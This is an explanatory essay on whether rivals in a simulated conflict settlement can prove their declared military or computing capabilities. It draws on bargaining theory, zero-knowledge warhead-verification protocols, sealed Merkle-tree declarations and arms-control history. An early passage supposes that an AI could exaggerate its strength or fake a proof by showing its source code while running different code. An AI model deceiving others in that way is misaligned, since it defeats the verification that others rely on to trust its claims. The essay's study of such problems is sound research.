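# Proving that declared capabilities are real: zero-knowledge proofs and arms-control verification as inputs to simulated conflict settlements

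## Why a settlement by simulation depends on true inputs

In a simulated conflict settlement, two rivals agree to run a model of the war they would otherwise fight and to treat the result as binding. The rivals may be states or AI systems. Each gives the model a declaration of the weapons, computing power and other resources it holds. The model estimates who would win, and the rivals divide whatever they were disputing based on that estimate. The idea is still theoretical.

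The current formal version of this idea comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organization that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems. Its research agenda covers "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party better off whatever strategy each began with. Simulated conflict is one example. The agents bargain as they would have anyway, but if they fail to agree, "they honor the outcome of a simulated war instead of waging a real war". The agenda cites single combat and counting coup (a custom of some Plains Indian peoples, in which a warrior won honor by touching an enemy and getting away) as historical precedents, but warns that both differ from the proposal in important ways.

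In one looser version of the idea, two AIs set on fighting either simulate the war or confine it to 1 percent of the universe, and commit in advance to accept the result. But each AI gets a better settlement by looking stronger than it is, so each has a reason to exaggerate. An AI able to prove a fact about itself may also be able to fake the proof, for instance by handing over its source code and running different code. Defenders of the idea reply that the two sides could agree on a checking procedure, with the side that doubts a claim promising the other a larger share if the check succeeds. The practical question is whether such procedures exist, and for which facts.

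The Center on Long-Term Risk raises the related worry that an agent may demand more if failed bargaining no longer leads to a real war, much as an insured driver may take less care. One remedy under study is to require an agent to make the same demands it would make if its counterpart had refused to take part in the simulated settlement. That rule addresses inflated demands but not exaggerated claims about military strength.

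### Private information as a cause of war

Political scientists studied the problem of exaggeration long before anyone applied it to AI. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational leaders go to war when both sides lose something by fighting and would be better off agreeing to the same result beforehand. His explanation is that leaders know things about their own forces and resolve that their rivals do not, and that they can gain by misrepresenting them. Leaders who disagree about each other's strength therefore can't simply settle the question by talking. A leader with a weak army has reason to make the same boast as a leader with a strong one, so the rival learns very little from it.

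Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1. A would win a war with probability p, and fighting would make A lose an amount a and B an amount b. War is then worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. A prefers any share above p − a to fighting, and B prefers any settlement that gives A less than p + b. Both therefore do better than by fighting if A's share falls between those limits, a range of width a + b. With p = 0.6 and losses of 0.1 each, both should accept a settlement that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7.

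Now suppose A has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 0.85. A will not settle for less than 0.75, while B, unaware of the weapon, will not concede more than 0.7. A can tell B about the weapon, but A would make the same claim if it had none. B therefore has to gamble. Powell (2006) describes a trade-off between risk and return, in which a larger offer is more likely to be accepted but leaves the state making it with less. In the example, B can concede 0.75 and have peace whether or not the weapon exists, or concede 0.5 and fight if it does. The lower offer leaves B with more on average whenever B puts the chance that the weapon exists below about 56 percent, so B can reason correctly and still end up at war.

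If A has the weapon it declares, the simulator correctly returns 0.85, and A and B could settle. If A does not have it, the simulator still returns 0.85 and B receives 0.15, half of the 0.3 it could expect from a real war. B would refuse that result if it knew the declaration was false. In general, B does at least as well by accepting as by fighting if the declaration overstates A's chance of winning by no more than b, B's cost of war. The inputs therefore do not have to be exact, and the more destructive a real war would be, the more error the settlement can tolerate. If B can only accept 0.15 or fight, it does at least as well by accepting when it thinks the weapon is at least 60 percent likely to exist.

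Fearon found one other explanation of war convincing, the commitment problem, in which a state may be unable to promise credibly that it will keep to a bargain. (He thought a third explanation, disputes over things that cannot be divided, was logically possible but weaker, since states can usually make side payments.) True inputs do not solve the commitment problem, because the loser of a simulated war still has its army and can break the settlement. They address only the problem of private information, though that may be the larger problem in a dispute between AI systems. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applied Fearon's model to conflict between people and AI systems. He concluded that disagreement about relative strength is especially likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure, the weapons would be new, and AI systems and people may analyze the same information in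 very different ways. Goldstein also expects AI capabilities to grow in jumps, so an accurate declaration could quickly go out of date.

### The claims inside a declaration

"We hold 400 missiles" looks like a single claim, but a simulator that uses it relies on at least six.

A count can establish that there are 400 objects, but the objects also have to be genuine missiles and not painted tubes. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston distinguish two ways of testing whether a warhead is genuine. Inspectors can check attributes, such as whether the item contains more than a minimum mass of plutonium, or compare it with a template, an item that both sides already accept as real. Attribute checks are easier to fool because, once the parties have fixed the thresholds, the host (the party that owns the items) knows which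 substitutions will pass. Template checks are stricter, but someone has to establish that the template itself is real.

A genuine missile may still not work. Its guidance may have failed, or its crew may never have launched one, and measuring the material in its warhead will not reveal either problem. The missile may also belong to someone else. An ally could lend a hundred missiles for the week of the inspection, and computing power is even easier to borrow, since companies rent out AI chips by the hour. A missile that an inspector counted in March may also be in another country by June, or the host may have swapped it for a dummy. To deal with this, inspectors maintain a chain of custody, using seals, tags and surveillance to tie the item they see now to the item they checked before.

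The last claim, that the declaration leaves nothing out, differs in kind from the others. A party can prove a lower bound, such as "at least 400 missiles", by showing the missiles, provided that it shows them all at once or the inspector tags each one so that none is counted twice. Showing missiles cannot prove an upper bound of 400, because a 401st could be somewhere the inspector has not looked. Evidence for an upper bound has to come from searching, or from reasoning about what the party could have built, bought and hidden.

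Arms-control treaties mostly set ceilings, so a party that cheats on one wants to hold more than it declares, whereas a party that cheats in a simulated war usually declares more than it holds. This helps simulated settlements, because a request to see the declared items can expose the most common lie. Upper bounds still matter, because a party that loses the simulation but keeps an undeclared reserve is well placed to reject the result. Some omissions also make the declarer look stronger, as when it lists its aircraft but not its fuel shortage. Whether a rival would choose to disclose anything is a separate question for game theory.

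An inspector can test a lower bound without examining every item. If 40 of the 400 missiles are fakes and the inspector picks 29 at random, the chance that all 29 are real is a little under 5 percent. The host must not know in advance which items the inspector will pick.

### Sealed declarations and proofs that reveal nothing else

Showing the items to a rival can make them less effective. A rival who inspects a missile closely learns how to defend against it, and one who inspects a secret method of breaking into computers can fix the flaw it exploits. Cryptography offers two tools for this problem.

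The simpler tool is the commitment, which is unrelated to Fearon's commitment problem. One party hands over a string of characters that hides its declaration, and can later reveal the declaration but cannot change it. One common method is to join the declaration to a long random number and run the two through a hash function, a formula whose output nobody can feasibly work backwards or match with a different input. Declarations are often guessable, so without the random number, a rival who expected a figure between 1 and 1,000 could hash all thousand possibilities and see which one matches.

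In a simulated settlement, commitments let both sides fix their declarations before either sees the other's, so neither can invent just enough air defense to beat the aircraft its rival has declared. But a party can still commit to a false declaration.

A zero-knowledge proof is a procedure by which a host convinces an inspector that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Ordinary proofs usually reveal more. For example, Glaser and colleagues point out that the natural way to prove that a large number is not prime is to write down its factors, which reveals them too. A zero-knowledge proof replaces the written argument with an exchange in which the inspector makes random choices. It is also complete, meaning that an honest host passes, and sound, meaning that a host making a false claim passes only with a small probability that the inspector can calculate.

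*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (*Nature*, 2014), by the same three researchers, gives the best-known illustration in arms control. Portside's *A New Way to Verify Nuclear Weapons, With Math* reprints the passage. The host has two cups, each holding the same secret number of marbles, x, between 1 and 100. She wants to prove that the numbers are equal without disclosing x. She prepares two buckets and says that each contains 100 − x marbles. The inspector chooses at random which cup is poured into which bucket. He then counts the marbles in both buckets, and if the host was honest, he finds 100 in each.

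Both counts are 100 whatever x is, so he could have predicted the result before the game started and learns nothing about x.

Suppose instead that the cups hold 60 and 50. The host can prepare buckets of 40 and 50, and if the inspector pairs the 60 with the 40 and the 50 with the 50, both totals are 100 and the host passes. With the opposite pairing, the totals are 110 and 90. No preparation can make both pairings total 100, because each bucket would have to reach 100 with either cup, which is possible only if the cups are equal. A cheating host therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/2. If she prepares fresh buckets each time, the rounds are independent, so she passes five with probability at most 1/32, or about 3 percent, and ten with probability below 0.1 percent. When she fails, she also loses some secrecy, because totals of 110 and 90 show the inspector that the cups differ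 by ten.

The 2012 paper by Glaser and colleagues contains an earlier version that gives the inspector better odds. The host prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same randomly chosen number of marbles in both buckets of a pair. The inspector opens nine pairs to check that they match, and the host pours her two bags of marbles into the tenth. A host with unequal bags must rig one pair to compensate, and she escapes detection only if the inspector leaves that pair closed, a chance of one in ten.

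The same logic can prove that someone possesses a piece of knowledge. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015), in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, give the example of a host who claims to know the prime factors of a very large number N. With the factors, it is easy to find square roots in arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by N; without them it is extremely hard. The exchange goes as follows:

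1. The inspector picks a secret number W, computes X = W² and sends X.
2. The host picks a random number R and sends back R² and X·R².
3. The inspector names one of those two numbers and asks for its square root.
4. The host answers, and the inspector checks the answer by squaring it.

A host who does not know the factors can prepare a correct answer to either request but not both, so each round catches a bluffing host half the time. The inspector would need both answers to work out a square root of X, but never receives both. Passing many rounds shows that the host knows the factors, but not that the host is the only one who does, which matters for anything that can be copied.

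A panel drawn mostly from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States reviewed the *Nature* proposal. Its main criticism, reported by Marleau and colleagues, was that a match proves only that the items are the same. This applies to the marbles as well. If both cups are empty and both buckets hold 100 marbles, the inspector sees what he would see with two full cups. Similarly, the panel noted that every warhead a state has ever declared could match every other, and all of them could be equivalent to an empty container. At least one item must therefore be a template authenticated by other evidence, such as the inspector having picked it from a deployed missile and kept it under seal ever since. The panel still thought that having the inspector choose after the host has finished preparing was one of the most valuable parts of the scheme, and that it would work with many kinds of detector.

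The panel also listed ways in which physical tests depart from the mathematics. Measurements are noisy, so an honest host sometimes fails. If an honest item failed 5 percent of rounds by chance, it would pass five rounds in a row only about 77 percent of the time, and the inspector could not treat one bad result as proof of fraud. A host with mixed motives might also fail a test on purpose. Marleau and colleagues recall Saddam Hussein's statement that he wanted his neighbors to think he had nuclear weapons, while he expected the CIA to work out that he did not. In the classical form of these proofs, the inspector also cannot use the transcript to convince anyone else, because he could have invented it. Cryptographers often want this property, but the parties to a treaty usually want evidence they can show to others, as would rivals who rely on an outside guarantor to enforce the simulator's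 verdict.

Secrecy is also limited because even a perfect proof reveals that the statement is true, and sometimes that is the valuable information. A rival that becomes certain a working attack on its air-defense network exists will start looking for the flaw, even with no hint of where to look. The parties therefore have to choose statements informative enough to change the simulation but vague enough to confirm safely.

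### Which evidence can test which claim

No single method can verify all six claims. Physical measurements are best for checking whether an item is genuine. The neutron version of the marble game uses detector counts instead of marbles, and *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016) describes a related method for confirming an object's structure and composition without revealing either. Neither method can establish who owns the object or what is in a warehouse elsewhere. That evidence has to come from seals, site visits and estimates of production.

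| Kind of evidence | What it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Game theory | Whether a rival gains by proving, hiding or faking its strength | Whether any particular item exists |
| Software proofs | Whether a sealed declaration obeys an agreed rule; whether the declarer holds certain information, such as a working software attack or an AI model | Whether the digital record matches physical objects |
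| Neutron comparison of warheads | Whether an item matches a template | Whether the template is real, and whether the item works |
| Identification of isotopes | Whether an item contains particular materials | Whether the item works, and who owns it |
| Exercises with real and mock warheads | Whether inspectors can follow an item through a working facility without learning its secrets | Items outside the exercise |
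| Treaty inspections | Whether declared items are where the declaration puts them | Items at sites that nobody declared |
| Estimates of AI compute | How much capacity a party could be hiding | What a given party actually holds |
| Experiments on AI chips | Whether a claim about computing power corresponds to actual chips | Chips that the party keeps out of the test |

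## Game theory: when rivals prove, hide or fake their strength

If a party can prove how strong it is, it often loses by keeping quiet. Economists call this unravelling, and *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) traces it to papers that Grossman and Milgrom each published in 1981. In these models, an informed party can withhold evidence but cannot forge it, and the other side draws conclusions from what that party withholds.

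Suppose A's chance of winning a war is 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, and B considers the three equally likely. They have agreed to give A a share equal to B's estimate of that chance. If A never offered proof, B would estimate 0.6, so an A with a 0.8 chance does better by proving it. Once B expects this, B takes silence to mean 0.4 or 0.6 and estimates 0.5, so an A with a 0.6 chance offers proof too. Only an A with a 0.4 chance is then left to stay silent, and B can infer that chance without proof.

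This fails under several conditions, most of which are common among armed rivals, so private information can still cause wars even where proof is possible.

The process stops partway if proving its strength lowers A's payoff too much. If a convincing demonstration lowers the payoff by 0.15, an A with a 0.8 chance of winning still offers one, because it ends up with 0.65 instead of the 0.5 it would get by staying silent. An A with a 0.6 chance would end up with 0.45, so it stays silent, and B cannot tell it from the weakest A.

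A weak A also benefits if B is unsure whether A can prove its strength. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that A has no means of proof, however strong it is. A silent A might then be strong but unable to show it. B's estimate for a silent A settles at 0.55, and the weakest A gets 0.15 more than it would if B knew the truth. Rivals could reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand on the same tools for proof, since neither could then claim to have none.

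Proving strength can also be pointless if the other side sets the terms. In the earlier example, a secret weapon raised A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.85, and war cost each side 0.1. If A proves that the weapon exists and B then makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, B concedes 0.75, which is what A expects from fighting. B keeps everything the two sides save by avoiding war. Ali and colleagues show that this kind of bargaining has many possible equilibria (sets of strategies in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone), including some in which the informed party reveals little or nothing. A binding simulation would give A a reason to prove the weapon if its rules gave A a share equal to A's simulated chance of winning, because A would then get 0.85 instead of 0.75.

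Even when proof is easy and worthwhile, a party can choose which truths to prove. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) describes a cautious player who picks the move with the better worst case. The opponent truthfully commits to one of the outcomes that could follow the left-hand move, which rules out the one the player feared. The player then moves left instead of right, and the opponent's payoff rises from 2 to 3. A declaration that lists aircraft but omits a fuel shortage works the same way, so the treaty has to list the facts that each side must prove.

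### When inspection exposes a weak point

Proof may also weaken the party that gives it. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give an example in which country 1 offers country 2 a share of some territory and the two fight if country 2 refuses. Country 1 does not know whether country 2's army is weak or strong. Country 2 also has a weak point at one of two sites. Country 1 would lose more from a sneak attack on the wrong site than it would gain from one on the right site, so at even odds it attacks neither. But inspectors who came to assess the army would also find the weak point.

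Country 1 makes the only offer, so a strong country 2 that proved its strength would get no more than war is worth to it, and it would also suffer the sneak attack. It therefore refuses inspection. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it makes a low offer, and a strong country 2 goes to war even though it could have proved its strength.

The problem arises because the inspectors learn both facts together. If country 2 could prove the strength of its army and reveal nothing else, it would no longer have this reason to refuse. A zero-knowledge proof is meant to make that possible. But DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that this kind of partial disclosure works only under certain conditions, and they propose making full disclosure conditional instead.

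Each side submits a "device", a binding rule that sets what the side reveals and how it acts, depending on the other side's rule. Country 2's device could reveal everything if country 1's device commits country 1 to making a fair offer and leaving the weak point alone. Otherwise it would reveal nothing and punish country 1. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any feasible outcome, provided each side expects at least as much as it could secure if the others punished it and kept their own secrets from it. This includes every outcome that avoids waste. Without verified disclosure, the parties can reach only outcomes in which nobody gains by lying about itself, and in some bargaining problems all of those outcomes are wasteful.

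The rules risk being circular, since whether each one discloses may depend on whether the other does. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this with computer programs that, with a small probability ε, disclose and cooperate without checking. Otherwise, each program runs its counterpart's program to find out what it would do. A shared random signal makes the programs skip the check at the same moments, so the chain of checks always ends. Cheating can still bring a small gain of at most u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1), where u is the largest payoff anyone could get. If ε is 1 percent, that is about 2 percent of u.

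This would be much harder in practice, because a country has to know that the program it reads is the one its rival will actually run, and reading the program may reveal the rival's secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could place copies of themselves in a sealed computing environment. The copies would inspect each other and report back only permitted information, and the environment would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out more. They acknowledge that no present institution or AI system is transparent enough for this, and that agents from different developers might not understand each other's commitments. Their theorem also assumes that whatever a party discloses is true, so it explains why a party might agree to prove its strength but doesn't provide a method of proof.

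### A settlement that depends on a secret exploit

An exploit, a secret method of breaking into a rival's computers, is a harder case because the rival can use the fact that must be proved.

In a simple example, two states, North and South, may go to war. If they fight, the loser hands over 20. War also costs the winner 2 and the loser 10, so the winner gains 18 and the loser loses 30. North always wins unless South has a secret exploit, in which case each side wins half the time and loses 6 on average. The exploit exists with probability 1/2. North can pay 3 for an audit of its systems, which finds and removes any exploit. The two states can also ask an arbitrator to simulate the war, in which case South pays 20 if it has no exploit and nothing if it has one.

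| North's choice | Payoff if South has an exploit | Payoff if South has none | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight without an audit | −6 | 18 | 6 |
| Accept arbitration | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Audit, then fight | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Suppose South always asks for arbitration. Even without an exploit, it loses nothing by asking, since it would lose 20 by giving in, so North learns nothing from the request. North would get 10 from arbitration and 6 from the war that the arbitrator simulates, but 15 from auditing its systems and then fighting. Arbitration every time is therefore not an equilibrium, even though it avoids the 12 that war would destroy.

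A simple calculation, not taken from a published model, shows how expensive the audit would have to be for North to accept arbitration. Let p now stand for the probability that the exploit exists, and c for the cost of the audit. Arbitration gives North 20(1 − p), and auditing and fighting gives it 18 − c. Accepting is at least as good when c is at least 20p − 2. At even odds, the audit would have to cost 8 or more. If it costs 3, North accepts only when it thinks the chance of an exploit is 25 percent or less. South might, however, give in after the audit instead of fighting a war it was sure to lose. North would then get 20 − c, and the threshold would rise to 20p, making arbitration harder to accept.

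A zero-knowledge proof that the exploit works would make North even less willing to accept. The proof hides the flaw, but North still learns that one exists. This raises p from 1/2 to 1, so the audit would have to cost at least 18, instead of 8, before North preferred arbitration.

Before the simulation, both sides could sign a treaty fixing the payment for every possible verdict. North would then learn about the exploit only from a verdict it was already bound to honor, much as it would in a real war, but without the destruction. This would stop North from using the verdict as a warning without being bound by it. But it wouldn't give North a reason to sign, because North still expects 10 from the treaty and 15 from an audit followed by war.

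The treaty also has to prevent audits after signing. If North could sign, spend 3 on an audit and show the arbitrator its repaired systems, it would collect 20, for a net gain of 17. The arbitrator would have to test South's exploit against North's systems as they stood on the day of signing, which both sides could record in sealed commitments. After a verdict in South's favor, North could also repair the flaw and attack for a net gain of 15, so the penalty for breaking the treaty would have to exceed 15.

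Better terms could persuade North to sign. If South paid 10 instead of nothing when it had an exploit, North would expect 15 from the treaty, the same as from auditing and fighting. South would still be much better off paying 10 than losing 30 in a war after an audit. A simulator that models only a surprise attack overstates the exploit's value because it leaves out North's ability to audit on suspicion alone.

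This example unrealistically assumes that the audit never fails. Suppose instead that South proves it has an exploit, and an audit would find it with probability q. Auditing and fighting then gives North an expected payoff of 18q − 6(1 − q) − 3, or 24q − 9. If q is below 3/8, that is less than the zero North gets from arbitration, so South can prove the exploit without giving North a reason to audit and fight.

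Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* (*International Security*, 2019/20) comes to a similar view of how states behave. It studies "clandestine capabilities", military assets that work only while they are secret. Revealing one invites countermeasures, but a state gets no political benefit from an asset it conceals. Most earlier scholars concluded that states have little reason to reveal such assets. Green and Long argue that in a long peacetime competition, states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it and if they doubt that the rival could counter it. In the example, South would risk less by proving one exploit if it had a second. Mahnken's think-tank study *Selective Disclosure* gives American cases of deliberate revelation, including the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft.

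### Which lie pays

A party that expects both sides to honor the simulation gains by exaggerating its strength, so the proofs that matter most are those showing it has at least the strength it declares. Hiding strength makes sense for a party that expects to fight anyway. Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* (2010) is the best-known analysis of that case.

Slantchev's example is China's entry into the Korean War. In late November 1950, American commanders estimated that there were at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" in North Korea, facing over 440,000 United Nations troops. China had moved in more than 300,000. The soldiers took winding mountain roads and hid by day, with orders to stand motionless if an aircraft appeared. They shattered the offensive that General MacArthur launched on November 24. But China's aim was to keep the Americans from taking the whole of Korea, and an open show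 of force might have achieved that without a fight. Slantchev argues that China also had to plan for deterrence to fail, which would have left the troops it had shown exposed to American air power.

In Slantchev's model, one state knows whether it is strong or weak and makes a demand. Its rival can accept or reject the demand. If the rival rejects it, it then decides whether to pay for extra forces before the war starts. Those forces are worth their cost only against a strong opponent. In some equilibria, a strong state sometimes makes the same modest demand as a weak one.

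Suppose a strong state wins 90 percent of the time against an unprepared rival and 70 percent against a prepared one, while a weak state wins 30 percent and 25 percent of the time, respectively. War costs each side 0.05 of the prize, and preparing costs the rival 0.08. According to Slantchev's formulas, the rival prepares only if it thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that its opponent is strong. If the rival starts at 50 percent, a strong state asks for a modest 0.47 of the prize a quarter of the time and for 0.83 otherwise. Feigning weakness this often leaves the rival's estimate at exactly 20 percent after a modest demand, so it does not prepare. In one such equilibrium, the rival rejects the modest demand half the time and the large one about 94 percent of the time, and the strong state expects 0.66 of the prize on average from either demand. The modest demand can match the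 large one because, although it asks for much less, it leaves the rival unprepared if war follows.

Unexpectedly, strong states feign weakness less often when a rival would lose more by being unprepared, because the rival then prepares as a precaution.

The Korean case motivates the model but does not test it, and if China wanted a war, as some historians think, there is no puzzle to explain. Still, the model weakens the inference behind unravelling, that a party offering no proof of strength is weak, because such a party may be strong and preparing to fight. It could also under-declare and then attack a rival that had relaxed, so upper-bound checks matter more when the parties have less trust in each other to honor the result.

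### Inspections that reveal enough to attack

Upper-bound checks are more intrusive because they require a search. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this intrusiveness is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. In their model, one state could arm in secret, and the other offers it concessions not to. Inspection must make cheating risky enough to deter it (the transparency requirement) without revealing so much that the inspecting state would rather attack than keep to the deal (the security requirement).

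Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, the transparency requirement is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

where λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that the other state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, S is the benefit that a cheat forfeits when caught, G is the gain from having the weapon and k is the cost of trying to get it. With λ = 0.2, S = 10, G = 30 and k = 2, a detection chance of 25 percent is enough. If the weapon is worth 50 instead of 30, the necessary chance rises to 75 percent.

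A deal is possible only if the inspection needed for transparency reveals no more about the host than the security requirement allows. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspection revealed nothing of military use, some deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon. That is a strong argument for inspection methods that show compliance and little else.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three groups of cases. The first is Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections. Most of the disputes concerned Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing weapons programs and protecting him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. On captured recordings, his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Senior American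 officials overlooked this danger and wrongly took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, as the unravelling argument would suggest. A rival explanation is that Saddam reportedly wanted to keep his neighbors guessing. In the usual version, he was bluffing to deter Iran, but Coe and Vaynman cite research by Koblentz that found no evidence for this and ample evidence against it.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and which spies could easily see under construction. They did not agree to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. Because France relied on a British guarantee against German attack, the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". A party that had exaggerated its strength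 in a declaration to a simulator would have the same reason to keep inspectors out.

Cold War talks on freezing nuclear forces failed in 1964, but the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) succeeded after satellites allowed each side to monitor the other without inspectors. Satellites could not reliably track the mobile missiles covered by the later talks on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized that it could not accept them itself. The treaty relied on narrower inspections, including a sensor at one factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

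Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure covers all the arming in those races, so it does not measure how much arming the trade-off caused. The cases are better evidence that governments worried about the trade-off, because much of that evidence comes from what officials wrote or said in private.

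The problem is milder for a party proving a lower bound, because it can choose which items to show and where. The difficulty also depends on the weapon. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar power, because ships are large and look nothing like civilian equipment.

Another proposal is to give a third party full access and let it report only whether the host has complied. Both sides would have to believe that the third party was impartial and that the other side's spies could not infiltrate it, and the inspectors in Iraq did not meet the second condition. An arbitrator running a simulated war would need even more trust, because it would hold the secrets of both sides.

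## Software proofs about declared weapons, exploits and AI models

Cryptography lets a party make a declaration without trusting an arbitrator with all of it. The party can submit the declaration sealed and later open only the parts an inspector asks about, or prove that the sealed contents obey a rule without opening them. These methods work on digital records, so they need other evidence that the records describe real things.

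### Sealed lists of tanks

The idea predates most of the cryptography that people would now use for it. *Verification of Limits on Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE)* (Garwin, 1990) proposed it for a treaty that NATO and the Warsaw Pact were then negotiating. The treaty would cover about 60,000 tanks, armored vehicles, aircraft and helicopters on each side. Counting them all at once would have halted both armies, and a count on a date set in advance would have shown compliance only on that date.

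Garwin suggested that each battalion send its headquarters an encrypted list of its equipment every day, including the serial number of a tag fixed to each item. The other side would receive a copy that it could not read. Inspectors would then pick a battalion at random, and that battalion's side would give them the key and the list in plain text. The inspectors would encrypt the plain text themselves to check that it matched the copy they already held, so a battalion could not rewrite its list after learning that inspectors were coming.

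The inspectors would next search the battalion's area and read the tags on the first 23 items they found. If 10 percent of the items there were missing from the list, the chance that all 23 were on it would be about 9 percent. Tags save a great deal of work because, without them, inspectors would have to find more than 200 tanks to detect a violation by a battalion that had declared 200.

This procedure catches a side that has more than it declares. In a simulated settlement, the more common lie is to declare too much, so inspectors would instead choose entries from the opened list and ask to see the items.

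Sealing a declaration does not make it true. When states signed the CFE treaty in November 1990 and exchanged figures for their forces, many delegates soon suspected that the Soviet Union had understated its holdings. According to an account published by the Federation of American Scientists, the new figures differed greatly from those Moscow had given negotiators in July 1988. Seals could have proved that Moscow had changed its figures, which the delegates already knew, but not which figures were right.

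### Opening a declaration one site at a time

In Garwin's scheme, each battalion has its own file and key. A Merkle tree lets a party commit to any number of items with one short string and still open them separately.

Suppose a state declares four sites. It writes a description of each site, adds a random number and hashes the result, which gives h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄. It then hashes these in pairs, and hashes the results together:

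- h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂)
- h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)
- root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

The state hands over only the root. To prove later that site 4 was in the declaration, it reveals the description and random number for site 4, along with h₃ and h₁₂. The inspector computes h₄ from the description and random number, combines it with h₃ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂ and checks that the result matches the root. He learns nothing about the other three sites, because he cannot work backwards from h₃ or h₁₂. Each time the number of items doubles, the proof needs one more hash, so a proof for a declaration of a million items needs about 20 hashes.

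In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019) designed a tree of this kind for North Korea. The United States had asked for a complete list of North Korea's nuclear sites at the start of any disarmament process. If the talks then collapsed, North Korea would have handed over a list of targets. Under the escrow, its diplomats could instead bring a string of 256 or 512 bits on a piece of paper, which would commit them to the whole list without disclosing any of it.

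The tree has a place for every point on a grid covering a map of the country. If the grid lines are one minute of latitude and longitude apart, there are 151,200 points. The coordinates of each point, written in binary, give the path from the root to its place. Perhaps 100 to 200 of these places would describe a site. The rest would contain a commitment to "nothing here", and an outsider couldn't tell them from the places that describe a site.

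Each entry has layers that the state can open at different times. The outer layer gives the facility's type and status, and includes a random number from the inspectors to show that the state prepared the entry after receiving the number. The inner layer gives the numbers of warheads and missiles and the amounts of uranium and plutonium, which the state might not reveal until just before an inspection. Inspectors would learn most by choosing sites at random, though Philippe and colleagues expect that North Korea might prefer to start with already known sites.

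The map also helps to test whether the declaration is complete. If the United States suspects activity at a place that North Korea has not revealed, it can send the coordinates and ask North Korea to open that entry, which the tree prevents North Korea from changing. If the entry describes a site, the two sides can schedule an inspection. If it is empty, North Korea has to accept a special inspection to show that nothing is going on there. Leaving out a site is therefore risky only if the United States has some reason to suspect the place.

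A state could use similar tools without a treaty partner. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes a state that announces its own limit on missiles deployed in silos. The state seals a declaration of which silos are empty, and a public source of random numbers determines which of those it must show to be empty. Anyone with access to commercial satellite images can then check those silos.

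### The warhead passport

Both of these schemes seal a declaration of forces at one moment, but real forces keep changing. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a sealed record for each warhead, called its "passport", that the owner updates every time something happens to the warhead. Zhukov and Perry had worked on the idea with the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, which demonstrated a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

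An entry records the time, the place, the warhead's status, the operation and the people who carried it out. It also gives serial numbers for the warhead's second stage and two parts that wear out, the tritium bottle and the battery. Other fields flag and explain any exception to the treaty's rules. To hide the fields, the owner hashes each one with its own random value, combines the hashes in a small Merkle tree and sends the tree's root to the other side.

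One field contains the root of the same warhead's previous entry. If the owner altered an old entry, its root would change, and so would every later root in the chain. The other side already holds the original roots, so it would notice the change once the owner had to open them. Until then, the roots look like unrelated random strings, so the other side cannot tell which ones belong to the same warhead, or even how many warheads there are.

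#### Proving that a sealed change obeys the rules

With each root, the owner sends a zkSNARK, a zero-knowledge proof in a single short message. Beforehand, the two sides translate the treaty's rules into an arithmetic circuit, a set of equations that have a solution only if the rules hold.

For example, suppose an entry contains a flag e that must be 0 or 1. The equation e(e − 1) = 0 enforces this, because no other number satisfies it. Suppose also that each new entry must be later than the previous one, and that t₁ is the previous entry's time and t₂ the new one's. The circuit can require the owner to write t₂ − t₁ − 1 in binary with a fixed number of digits, and apply the same equation to each digit. If the new entry were not later, t₂ − t₁ − 1 would be negative and the owner could not write it that way. The zkSNARK proves that the owner knows values that satisfy all the equations, without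 revealing the values.

Perry and Zhukov compiled their rules with the help of retired American officials who had worked with the US and Russian inventory systems. Under the US rules, a transfer of custody must name two different people. The Russian rules require that replacing a part change at least one serial number and that major maintenance take place at a central storage site. Journeys must take a plausible time for the distance and means of transport. The specific rules are illustrative because the real procedures are secret.

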